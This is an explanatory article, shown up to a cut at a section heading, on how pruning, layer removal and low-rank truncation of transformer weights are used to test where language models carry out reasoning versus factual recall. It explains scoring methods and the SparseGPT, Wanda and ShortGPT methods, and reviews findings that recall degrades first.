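# Pruning and low-rank compression as tests of where transformers carry out reasoning

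## What is damaged, and what could the damage show?

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude. It turns a text into numbers, passes them through a stack of near-identical layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Each layer's computation depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Engineers often want fewer weights, because a smaller model needs less memory and runs faster. So they set some weights to zero, which is called pruning, or replace a large matrix of weights with a simpler approximation, which is called low-rank compression.

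The same operations can serve as experiments. If a model with a piece removed can still name Canberra as the capital of Australia but can no longer work out the change from a twenty, the piece presumably had more to do with arithmetic than with geography. Researchers have run many versions of this test to learn which parts of a transformer carry out reasoning and which store facts. The results look contradictory at first sight. Removing individual weights seems to damage factual recall first, removing whole layers seems to damage mathematics first, and removing certain small components of a matrix sometimes improves the answers. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) of about 1 to 70 billion parameters, and nobody knows how far it applies to the largest commercial systems.

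Pruning began as compression. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla pruned a network with 2,578 free parameters that recognised handwritten zip-code digits. They wanted better generalisation and more speed, and with retraining they could delete about 60% of the parameters with almost no change in performance. They also removed the entire second-to-last layer from an earlier, larger network, which halved its parameter count. The mean squared error on the test set rose by half, but the share of misclassified test digits fell, so whether the layer mattered depended on the measure used. Understanding the network was at most a side interest in this work. Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992) listed "rule extraction" last among the uses of its successor method.

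The term "ablation" and the reasoning behind it come from neuroscience, where experimenters have destroyed bits of tissue for some two hundred years to find out what the tissue did. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, applied the procedure to a network that steered a robot guiding a metal loop along a curved wire. They divided the neurons of one layer into ten groups, silenced one group at a time, and recorded how the movement changed. Removing a given group shifted the movement in a consistent direction, which they interpreted as localisation of function, though no single removal abolished a movement altogether. Artificial networks are easier to study this way than brains, because a researcher can measure and manipulate every variable in them exactly, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction*, and can also undo the lesion afterwards.

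### The parts of a transformer

Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The layers, also known as blocks, do not replace this vector. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total as the residual stream: at any depth it is simply the original vector plus the output of every earlier layer. A standard block makes two additions, one from its attention module and one from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, with $h_{\ell-1}$ for the stream that enters block $\ell$:

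$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors.

Attention moves information from one token position to another. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with four matrices. The query and key matrices settle where the information comes from: the better the query of the current token matches the key of an earlier one, the more that earlier token counts. The value matrix extracts what the head will carry across, and the output matrix converts it into a vector that the head adds to the stream at the current position. For one head this comes to

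$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \Delta h = W_O\, V A^\top$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values for all tokens, $d_{\text{head}}$ is their length, and the softmax turns the match scores for each token into shares that add up to one.

The MLP, by contrast, processes each position separately. In the classic version an input matrix expands the vector, typically to four times its length, a nonlinear function acts on every entry, and an output matrix brings the result back to the original length. Recent models mostly use a gated version, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed and which has three matrices where the classic one has two:

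$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

The gate and up matrices each expand the vector, $\odot$ multiplies their results entry by entry, and the down matrix shrinks the product. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), this design is now standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. The names matter because many removal experiments target only one of these matrices.

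As a rule of thumb, attention routes information between tokens, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts, which is roughly how *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the division. If this division held strictly, damaging the MLPs should make a model lose facts, while damaging attention should impair other abilities. Removal experiments can test this.

Researchers damage this structure by removing individual weights, whole blocks or attention heads, or directions inside a matrix. Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero and leaves the shape of the network unchanged; sparsity is the fraction of weights set to zero. Layer removal deletes a whole block. The network can still run only because blocks add to the stream, so the deleted block's input passes straight to the next block and all the dimensions still fit. The later blocks, however, receive a sum unlike any they received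 in training. Head ablation silences a single attention head. Rank truncation removes directions inside a matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction and multiplies it by a strength, called the singular value. Rank truncation keeps the components with the largest singular values and drops the rest.

Even a simple removal is easy to get wrong in code. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of zeroing a head. The obvious method zeroes a slice of the attention module's output, but the output projection has already mixed the heads, so the slice contains contributions from all of them. The correct method zeroes the head before this mixing. On a copying task, the two methods' effects were almost uncorrelated across heads (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not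 overlap. Two papers that both report "removing a head" may therefore have damaged quite different parts of the model's computation.

### From damage to function

In the basic inference, researchers remove part of a model, measure several abilities, and credit that part with whichever abilities got worse. Four terms help describe how much one can conclude from such a result.

A part is *necessary* for an ability if the ability fails without it, as a torch fails without its battery. That is less informative than it sounds. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of claims about attention heads, defines necessity by reliable damage and adds that it does not identify what information the component carries or why the model needs it. (The battery, after all, does not shine.)

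A part is *sufficient* if the ability survives with that part alone. If either of two keys opens a front door, each key is sufficient and neither is necessary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often show that changing some set of components changes a behaviour, then write as if they had found *the* mechanism, when other pathways might produce the same behaviour. To test sufficiency by pruning, researchers must remove everything except the part in question, which damages the model much more than removing only that part.

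*Localisation* is the claim that an ability depends on an identifiable part more than on the rest. A drop in performance after removing one layer supports localisation only if removing other layers does less harm. The head-ablation study made this comparison with some care. It picked its five most important heads on one half of the data, then used the other half to compare the effect of ablating them with that of ablating control heads, drawn at random a thousand times.

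A *dissociation* occurs when damage impairs one ability and spares another. A sprained ankle stops a woman from running but doesn't affect her handwriting, while a broken wrist does the reverse. Together, the two injuries make a double dissociation. A single dissociation is weak evidence that two abilities rely on different parts, because one may just be more demanding. The same sprained ankle can stop her from running but not from walking, though she uses the same legs for both. Likewise, if damage to a model ruins competition mathematics and spares simple recall, the mathematics may already have been closer to failing. That explanation would be much harder to defend if other damage impaired recall and spared the mathematics.

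### What counts as reasoning

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines knowledge retrieval as recalling relevant information with little or no transformation, and reasoning as deriving it from other information through intermediate operations such as inference, calculation, comparison or keeping track of a changing state. The paper treats the two as ends of a continuum, since most tasks need both.

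Few papers on damage are this careful, and the word "reasoning" covers a wide range of tasks. It can mean completing a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the model only has to copy the right name from the prompt, or solving competition problems that take a strong student an hour. Two papers can also classify the same benchmark differently, which a reader comparing only their headline findings would not notice. Wang and colleagues count MathQA, a multiple-choice test of mathematical word problems, as reasoning-centric, while *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports its MathQA results under knowledge tasks.

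It is therefore safer to look at the benchmarks themselves. Six come up again and again:

| Benchmark | Task | Usual form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems of 2 to 8 steps | Written solution with a final number |
| MATH500 | 500 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition mathematics | Written solution with a final answer |
| AIME | A US invitational mathematics exam, 15 hard problems per paper | Written solution with a whole number from 0 to 999 |
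| TriviaQA | Trivia questions that test recall | A few written words |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | Choice among four options |
| HellaSwag | Finding the plausible ending to a short description of an everyday scene | Choice among four options |

Many of the experiments use GSM8K, a set of 8,500 math word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Human writers composed the problems, and 1,000 of them form the test set. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. The solution goes from 8 dozen to 96 cookies to 6 each. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem in the set. Each step is easy but depends on the one before, and the model must also understand the English and know that a dozen is twelve. A drop on GSM8K after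 damage could therefore come from a failure to do the arithmetic, connect the steps, understand the English or recall a fact.

### Likelihood scoring and generative evaluation

There are two main ways to score a model, and the choice substantially affects conclusions about damage.

The difficulty behind both is that a correct answer can be worded in many ways. The best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who develop the widely used LM Evaluation Harness, call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). The most common workaround is to turn open questions into multiple choice.

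Likelihood scoring then needs no written answer at all. The harness, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes it, computes the log-likelihood of every answer option given the question. If option $a$ consists of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and $q$ is the question, its score is

$$s(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

and the item counts as correct if the right option scores highest. Some researchers divide by the length of the option, so that long answers do not lose out merely for being long. Others score only the letters A to D. These details are not small. Biderman and colleagues ran intact models on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, in two common prompt styles. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% when the harness scored the answer texts and 81.3% with an MMLU-style prompt. Falcon-7B went the other way, from 40.2% to 25.9%,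 about what guessing would give. Many pruning papers report smaller differences than that as findings about the damage.

In generative evaluation, the model writes an answer, often with intermediate steps, and a program compares the final result with the reference answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that likelihood scoring is more common for models that have only been pretrained, while generative evaluation is standard for models further trained as assistants.

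Much of a model's accuracy on math problems depends on the steps it writes out. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer to GSM8K problems, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports a larger drop on problems from the 2025 AIME. When the models received no ready-made reasoning but could write freely, OLMo-3.1-32B scored 28% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 46%. When they had to complete a phrase like "Thus, the answer is" straight away, both scored zero. Likelihood scoring resembles this second condition, in that the model can't write out any reasoning first.

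Generation is also less forgiving. Suppose, for illustration, that a solution takes 200 tokens and any wrong token ruins it. If a damaged model has a 99.9% chance of getting each token right, about 82% of its solutions will be correct. If the chance is 99%, only 13% will be. Scores on a likelihood test with short options would hardly change. A model that has lost all ability also still scores about 25% on four-option questions by guessing, but close to nothing on GSM8K. And a damaged model may do the sum correctly but put the answer where the scoring program can't find it, which counts as an error in mathematics.

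Song and colleagues tested how much the measured damage depends on the scoring method. They removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and used MMLU for every test, so that the subject matter stayed the same. With likelihood scoring, the losses came mainly from removing the earliest layers, and most of the others looked dispensable. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deep layers also hurt substantially. Song and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency draw on the whole depth of the network. The claim about consistency seems safer than the one about reasoning, because an MMLU question needs the same knowledge and inference under either protocol, and the only requirement that generation certainly adds is to keep producing coherent text.

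This makes one very common comparison hard to interpret. A paper that compares HellaSwag, scored by likelihood, with GSM8K, scored by generation, changes both the ability tested and the scoring method. TriviaQA is a better match for GSM8K because both require written answers, but a TriviaQA answer takes a few tokens and a worked GSM8K solution takes a hundred or more. Mathematics can also be scored by the easier method. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) recasts generative benchmarks, including GSM8K, as likelihood and multiple-choice tests, so the same problems can be scored with and without a written solution.

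## How do the methods choose what to remove?

A model with 8 billion weights can lose half of them in more ways than anyone could ever try. Each method therefore needs a rule that ranks the parts, so that the researcher can remove the ones at the bottom. A matrix with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show how much the rules differ:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row holds the weights behind one output, and each column holds the weights that act on one input, so the first output is $2x_1 + x_2$. Suppose that over some sample text the first input has a norm of 1 and the second a norm of 10. (The norm here is the square root of the sum of an input's squared values over all tokens, so the second input is typically ten times as large.)

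### Individual weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. The researcher picks a sparsity, sorts the weights by absolute value and sets the smallest ones to zero, without running any text through the model. In the top row of $W$, this removes the 1 and keeps the 2. The result also depends on which weights are ranked together. If all four entries of $W$ go into one list, 50% sparsity removes the 0 and the 0.5, so the second output is zero for every input.

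Many small vision networks can lose half their weights this way with little loss of accuracy. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) showed on Meta's OPT-175B that language models can't. The model stayed accurate only up to about 10% sparsity. At 50%, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.35 to about 43,000. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. OPT's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the pruned model did little better than picking at random.

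Le Cun and colleagues had already argued in 1990 that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. They defined the saliency of a parameter as the change in training error that its deletion causes. Deleting every parameter in turn and retesting the network would have taken far too long, so they estimated the change with a Taylor series. If the parameters $u_i$ change by $\delta u_i$, the error $E$ changes by

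$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j + \dots$$

where the $g_i$ are the slopes of the error and the $h_{ij}$ its second derivatives, or curvatures. After training has converged the network sits at a minimum, so the slopes are zero and the first sum vanishes. Le Cun and colleagues also ignored the interactions between different parameters, which removes the third sum, and everything beyond the quadratic terms. Deleting parameter $k$ means changing it by $-u_k$, which leaves

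$$s_k = \tfrac12\, h_{kk}\, u_k^2$$

A large weight can therefore have a low saliency if the error barely curves in its direction. The full procedure is to train the network, compute the saliencies, delete the weights with the lowest, retrain and repeat. On the digit network, this raised the error much less than deleting weights by magnitude. Random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same graph. The sum of the saliencies predicted the actual rise in error well until about 30% of the parameters were gone. After that, the neglected terms became too large to ignore, because removing several weights together can do harm even when removing any one of them would not.

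Hassibi and Stork kept the interactions between weights. They tested the three criteria on a small network trained to compute XOR, whose output is on when exactly one of two inputs is on, and found that only theirs deleted the right weights every time. Their criterion requires a matrix with one entry for every pair of parameters, which meant about 6.5 million entries for the digit network and would mean $6.4\times10^{19}$ for a model with 8 billion weights.

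Frantar and Alistarh made the idea affordable by giving up on the model's overall error. SparseGPT treats each weight matrix as a separate problem and tries to keep that matrix's output the same on calibration data, the text run through the model to decide which weights can go:

$$\min_{M,\,\widehat W}\ \big\lVert W X - (M \odot \widehat W)\,X \big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $X$ holds the recorded inputs, $M$ is a mask of ones and zeros, and $\widehat W$ contains the surviving weights, whose values may change. The curvature matrix for this smaller problem is $H = XX^\top$, up to a constant factor. It has one entry per pair of inputs, and all rows of $W$ can share it. The algorithm runs as follows.

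1. Feed 128 segments of web text, each 2,048 tokens long, through the model and record the inputs to the matrix.
2. Compute the inverse $H^{-1}$, with a small constant added to the diagonal of $H$ for stability.
3. Go through the columns from left to right in blocks of 128. Within each block, mark for deletion the weights with the smallest error $\varepsilon_m = w_m^2 / [H^{-1}]_{mm}$.
4. Zero each marked weight and shift the weights to its right in the same row by the matching entries of $\delta = -\dfrac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\,H^{-1}_{:,m}$, which offsets as much of the loss as possible.
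5. Move on to the next matrix.

In the top row of the example, if the two inputs are uncorrelated, deleting the 2 produces an error of 4 and deleting the 1 produces an error of 100. SparseGPT therefore deletes the 2, whereas magnitude pruning would delete the 1. If the inputs partly overlap, with a cosine of 0.5 between them, the errors fall to 3 and 75. After deleting the 2, SparseGPT raises the remaining weight from 1 to 1.1 so that the second input partly replaces the first. On OPT-175B at 50% sparsity, SparseGPT achieved a perplexity of 8.21, slightly better than the intact model's.

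The adjustment in step 4 helps with compression but makes it harder to tell what the deleted weights did. If an ability survives SparseGPT, the deleted weights may have been irrelevant to it, or the algorithm may have adjusted the remaining weights to compensate.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, dropped the adjustment altogether. Their method, Wanda, gives each weight the score

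$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

and removes the lowest-scoring share of every row, so that weights compete only with others that feed the same output. The top row of the example scores $2\times1=2$ and $1\times10=10$, and the 2 goes. One pass of calibration text through the model is enough: Wanda prunes a layer, then computes the inputs to the next layer with the pruned weights in place.

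The Wanda score includes the input because, in language models above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few entries of the hidden vectors grow to about 100 times the typical size, and zeroing them badly damages the model's predictions. A small weight attached to such an entry can matter more than a large weight elsewhere, which magnitude pruning cannot detect. The Wanda score essentially restates earlier criteria. Sun and colleagues show that its square equals SparseGPT's error when all interactions between inputs are dropped. The square is also the old saliency $\tfrac12 h u^2$, applied to the error in a single output instead of the error of the whole network.

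Sun and colleagues compared the methods at 50% sparsity on seven tasks from the LM Evaluation Harness. LLaMA-7B's average score fell from 60.0% to 46.9% under magnitude pruning, 54.2% under Wanda and 54.9% under SparseGPT. LLaMA-65B's fell from 67.0% to 62.7%, 66.7% and 66.3% respectively. Which weights are removed evidently matters far more here than adjusting the rest afterwards. This makes Wanda better suited to a damage experiment, because the pruned model still uses its original weights for whatever it can do.

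Both methods leave parts of the network unchanged. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned models of up to 33 billion parameters. They followed the usual practice of pruning only the attention and MLP matrices, which held over 97.5% of the parameters, and leaving the embeddings, normalisation and final output layer alone. Both methods also depend on the calibration text. Frantar and Alistarh chose generic web pages so that no test material could leak into the pruning. But if an input is close to zero on ordinary web pages and large only in algebra, its weights will look expendable.

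### Whole layers

For layer removal it helps to write a whole block as a single addition to the residual stream, as Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, do:

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + f\big(x^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Without block $\ell$, the next block receives $x^{(\ell)}$ where it used to receive $x^{(\ell+1)}$. Its input has therefore changed by exactly $f(x^{(\ell)})$, the deleted block's contribution. If that contribution is small compared with the stream, the next block gets nearly its usual input and should add nearly its usual output. To a first approximation, the disturbance after the next block is

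$$\big(I + J_{\ell+1}\big)\,f\big(x^{(\ell)}\big)$$

where the matrix $J_{\ell+1}$ describes how strongly that block's addition responds to small changes in its input. Each later block contributes another factor of this form. A block that changes little is cheap to delete as long as these factors don't magnify the change on its way to the output. Deleting an early block is riskier, other things being equal, because more factors follow.

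The two standard scores measure the size of the change and ignore the factors. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, call theirs Block Influence:

$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x^{(\ell)}\cdot x^{(\ell+1)}}{\lVert x^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x^{(\ell+1)}\rVert}\right]$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors entering and leaving the block, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the tokens of a calibration text, here a collection of books. The method scores every block and deletes a chosen number of the lowest-scoring ones, which need not be adjacent.

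Gromov and colleagues instead look for one run of $n$ consecutive blocks. They measure the angle across the whole run, at the last token of each sample, since only that position draws on the entire text:

$$d\big(x^{(\ell)},x^{(\ell+n)}\big) = \frac1\pi \arccos\left(\frac{x^{(\ell)}\cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x^{(\ell+n)}\rVert}\right)$$

The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. They average it over many samples, find the starting block with the smallest average distance, delete the $n$ blocks beginning there, and connect the two ends. They can then fine-tune the model to repair the join, but this makes the experiment harder to interpret, as SparseGPT's adjustment does. For a single block, the two scores give much the same information. For example, a cosine of 0.98 gives a Block Influence of 0.02 and an angular distance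 of about 0.064.

Deep blocks tend to score low, partly for a reason unrelated to what they have learned. Most current models are *pre-norm*, which means each module takes a normalised copy of the stream as input and adds its output to the unnormalised stream. Men and colleagues show that in such a model with random weights, the length of the stream grows roughly with the square root of depth, while each block's addition stays about the same size. The cosine between a block's input and output is then roughly $\sqrt{\ell/(\ell+1)}$, which is 0.71 for $\ell=1$ and 0.98 for $\ell=30$. Even an untrained network would therefore appear to have redundant deep layers. Trained models show the same pattern, so a low score is weaker evidence than it seems that a deep block does little.

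Pre-norm design also links layer removal to weight pruning. With the normalisation included, a block's two additions are

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{norm}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(h'))$$

If the attention module and the MLP both output zero, $h'=h$ and $h_{\text{out}}=h$, so the block passes its input through unchanged. (In the older post-norm design, two rescalings would remain, because normalisation acts on the stream itself after each addition.) Deleting a layer is therefore the same as pruning its weights to 100% sparsity and leaving every other layer intact. Wanda cannot do this, because it removes the same fraction of weights from every row of every matrix. So when weight pruning and layer removal damage different abilities, the difference may come from how each method distributes the removed weights across the network.

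Deep layers can generally be removed with little damage, but the last layer is an exception. Men and colleagues tested its two modules separately in Llama-2-7B. Zeroing the attention module raised the model's perplexity on book text from 7.60 to 7.65, zeroing the MLP raised it to 12.35, and zeroing both raised it to 13.37. They suggest that the last MLP is in effect part of the final step that picks the next token.

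*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that a score that ignores everything after the block is worthless in the worst case. For any dataset of distinct inputs, it is possible to construct a transformer with perfect accuracy in which removing the lowest-scoring layer reduces accuracy to zero, even when that layer's score is arbitrarily close to zero. In this construction, the layer makes a tiny change that later layers amplify, while other layers make large changes that never affect the answer.

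OLMo, a real open model from the Allen Institute for AI, comes close to the constructed worst case. Its layer 16 has a very low cosine score, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average over ten datasets. Across the middle layers of three models, Hinostroza and colleagues found that the cosine score correlated moderately with the effect on accuracy in Pythia (0.46 in absolute value), weakly in Mistral (0.23) and very weakly in OLMo (0.15). They also report that the score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, but this is a harsh test, since 28 layers with similar effects will hardly ever come out in exactly the right order. Their figure for substantial errors, 53.6%, is more informative.

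They propose instead to delete each layer in turn and measure the accuracy lost. By this measure, a layer's importance depends heavily on the task. Removing block 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct, a set of mathematical problems, and by about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions. The cosine scores looked much the same on every dataset, so they could not have revealed this difference.

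Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues (2026), in *Output-Aware Block Influence*, restored the missing factors. They took the vectors entering and leaving each block, applied a matrix that estimates how a small change at a given layer affects the final residual stream on average, and then computed the cosine. The benefit was largest for Gemma-3-12B. Removing any one of several blocks between about 20 and 28 multiplies this model's perplexity by up to 20, although the vectors entering and leaving these blocks are very similar. Ordinary Block Influence selected some of these blocks, and removing eight blocks raised perplexity from 33.4 to 1.58 million. The corrected score avoided them, and perplexity rose only to 72.5. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B benefited less from the corrected score, gaining about 7 points of accuracy with eight blocks removed, because the two scores agreed on three quarters of the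 blocks in these models.

A related assumption is that if two layers produce similar representations, one of them is redundant. Garcia (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *No Free Swap*. Deleting the layer picked by a standard measure of representational similarity raised perplexity by 9.6%. Garcia also picked a layer by swapping pairs of layers and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Deleting that layer raised perplexity by 2.5%.

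Even when a method measures the output directly, its choice of what to remove depends on the text and the measure used. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) compared seven search algorithms for choosing layers under different calibration settings, including perplexity on web text and a likelihood margin on tasks, and found that the setting mattered more than the algorithm.

### Directions inside a matrix

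The components that rank truncation keeps or drops come from the singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

The input directions $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions $u_i$. Truncating to rank $r$ replaces $W$ with the sum of its first $r$ components. This saves memory only when $r$ is fairly small, because storing the sum takes about $r(m+n)$ numbers, compared with $mn$ for the full $m\times n$ matrix. For a square matrix, $r$ has to be below half the full rank.

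The example matrix has singular values of about 2.25 and 0.44. Keeping only the first component gives

$$W_1 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.98 & 1.04 \\ 0.21 & 0.11 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every entry has changed, including the zero, which is now 0.21. No individual weight is missing, but the matrix no longer produces any output for one mixture of the two inputs, roughly $-0.47$ parts of the first to $0.89$ of the second.

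*The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank* (Eckart and Young, 1936) showed that, of all matrices of rank $r$, the truncated sum has the smallest total squared difference from the original. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem extends the result to other ways of measuring the difference, including the spectral norm, which is the largest error that any input of length 1 can produce. That error equals the first singular value left out, here 0.44 (*Optimal low-rank matrix approximation*, 2018).

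The guarantee concerns the matrix, though, and a model depends on the matrix's outputs. The theorem gives equal weight to all input directions, whereas in the example the second input is ten times as large as the first. The table compares the methods by both standards, assuming uncorrelated inputs and letting weights compete within their rows:

| Method | What it removes | Squared change in the matrix | Squared change in the output |
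|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | The 1 and the 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Wanda | The 2 and the 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Rank-1 truncation | The component of strength 0.44 | 0.2 | 15.5 |

Rank truncation does best by the first standard and Wanda by the second, and Wanda is the worst of the three at preserving the matrix itself. (Other methods choose their directions by the curvature of the loss, which brings the data back in.)

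Researchers who use these methods thus decide what counts as unimportant before they test reasoning. Depending on the method, it can mean a weight close to zero, a small effect on one matrix's output, a small change in the direction of the residual stream, or a small singular value. None of these criteria refers to an ability. If a pruned model loses the ability to recall capitals before it loses the ability to add, the model may store the two differently, or the weights used for capitals may score lower under the chosen rule. Repeating the same tests on the same model with a second rule would help distinguish these explanations.

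Some researchers use performance on the task to choose what to remove, as Hinostroza and colleagues do with their accuracy score. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) do the same for rank truncation in *The Truth is in There*. Their method, LASER, truncates one matrix at a time. It searches over the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction of the full rank to keep, then selects the combination that most improves performance on the task. Within each matrix, the singular values determine which components to remove. With so many combinations, some would probably raise the score by luck, so any improvement has to hold up on questions that the search did not use.

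## Which abilities fail first when individual weights are removed?

Factual recall fails first, according to an early and still influential comparison. In 2023, Jin and colleagues pruned six language models of 12 to 33 billion parameters and measured how well they could recall facts from training and use information in the prompt. The models, from the OPT, LLaMA and Pythia families, are now old, and none of them writes long chains of reasoning. The study's design is less dated because its tasks range by degrees from pure recall to pure use of the prompt.

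At one end are closed-book questions, such as who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*, which the model must answer from memory. In the open-book version, the prompt includes a passage that names Jack Higgins, so the model can copy the answer, though it may still be remembering it. A third version supplies a passage with a made-up answer and counts only that answer as correct, so memory doesn't help. At the other end is a task that requires no factual knowledge. The prompt lists 32 rows of four whole numbers, each row with a label, and the model must label a new row. Jin and colleagues drew a new labelling rule at random for every prompt, so the model can only work it out from the examples, which researchers call in-context learning. The simplest rule is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results, and picks the label based on whether the total exceeds a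 threshold.

For each task, the table shows the highest sparsity at which the average accuracy of four OPT and LLaMA models pruned with SparseGPT stayed within 5%, in relative terms, of the intact models' accuracy.

| Task | Where the answer comes from | Sparsity tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed book | Memory | 30% |
| WebQuestions, closed book | Memory | 40% |
| TriviaQA, open book | Memory or the prompt | 50% |
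| NaturalQuestions, open book | Memory or the prompt | 60% |
| DisentQA, passage contradicts the facts | The prompt | 70% |
| Linear classifier | A pattern in the prompt | 60% |
| Two-layer neural network | A pattern in the prompt | 60% |
| Decision tree | A pattern in the prompt | 70% |

Pruning raised a few scores. OPT-30B improved by 9.7% on the questions with made-up answers, perhaps because pruning weakened the memorized facts the model had to override.

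The order of the tasks held up when Jin and colleagues changed the method and the models, but the gaps shrank. With Wanda, closed-book TriviaQA tolerated 30% sparsity, open-book TriviaQA 40% and the linear classifier 50%. For two versions of Pythia-12B, the figures were 20%, 30% and 50%. Jin and colleagues also checked whether the classification task was simply too easy to break. They doubled the length of the rows to eight numbers, and the models tolerated 80% sparsity. (With sixteen numbers, even the intact models did little better than guessing.)

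The 5% criterion somewhat favours the classification tasks, because random guessing gets 50% on a task with two labels but about zero on TriviaQA. If the intact model gets 70% of the labels right, a pruned model can fall to 66.5% and still count as unharmed, although it has lost more than a sixth of the margin over guessing. The question-answering tasks show the same gap between recalling facts from memory and using information in the prompt, and they are better evidence because guessing adds almost nothing to their scores.

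### Does the loss of facts tell us where facts are stored?

Jin and colleagues interpreted their result partly as localisation. If in-context learning survives the removal of 60% of the weights, a fairly small share of weights must be responsible for it, and pruning might help to find them. But their control experiment better supports a different explanation, that recall suffers when a model has fewer weights, whichever weights those are. The experiment compared OPT models, which Meta trained in several sizes on the same amount of text. Closed-book accuracy fell by more than 5% from the 30B model to the 13B model, while on open-book questions even the 6.7B model stayed within 5% of the 30B one. The smaller models were trained from scratch and share no weights with the 30B model, so the drop in recall can't be due to the removal of particular weights.

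They conjecture that the number of parameters needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, whereas one general procedure can learn many kinds of pattern from a prompt without needing more parameters for each. This would explain the whole table whether or not facts and procedures sit in particular parts of the network.

To test location, Jin and colleagues pruned LLaMA-13B's attention modules and MLPs separately. The two cuts looked equally harmful on the linear classifier, but on closed-book TriviaQA, removing 60% of the MLP weights reduced accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. This fits the rule of thumb that MLPs retrieve facts, but it could also reflect the number of weights removed. This model's MLPs hold about twice as many weights as its attention modules, so pruning the same percentage removes about twice as many. If recall depends on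 the number of weights, pruning the MLPs should do more damage even when facts are spread evenly over the network. The equal damage on the classifier, despite the smaller number of attention weights removed, suggests that each attention weight matters more for in-context learning than each MLP weight.

All these tasks require only a few tokens of output, and the model never has to write out a solution. The experiments show that recall is more fragile than reading and pattern-matching, but they don't show how pruning affects the kind of reasoning that GSM8K and AIME test.

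### The same test on reasoning models

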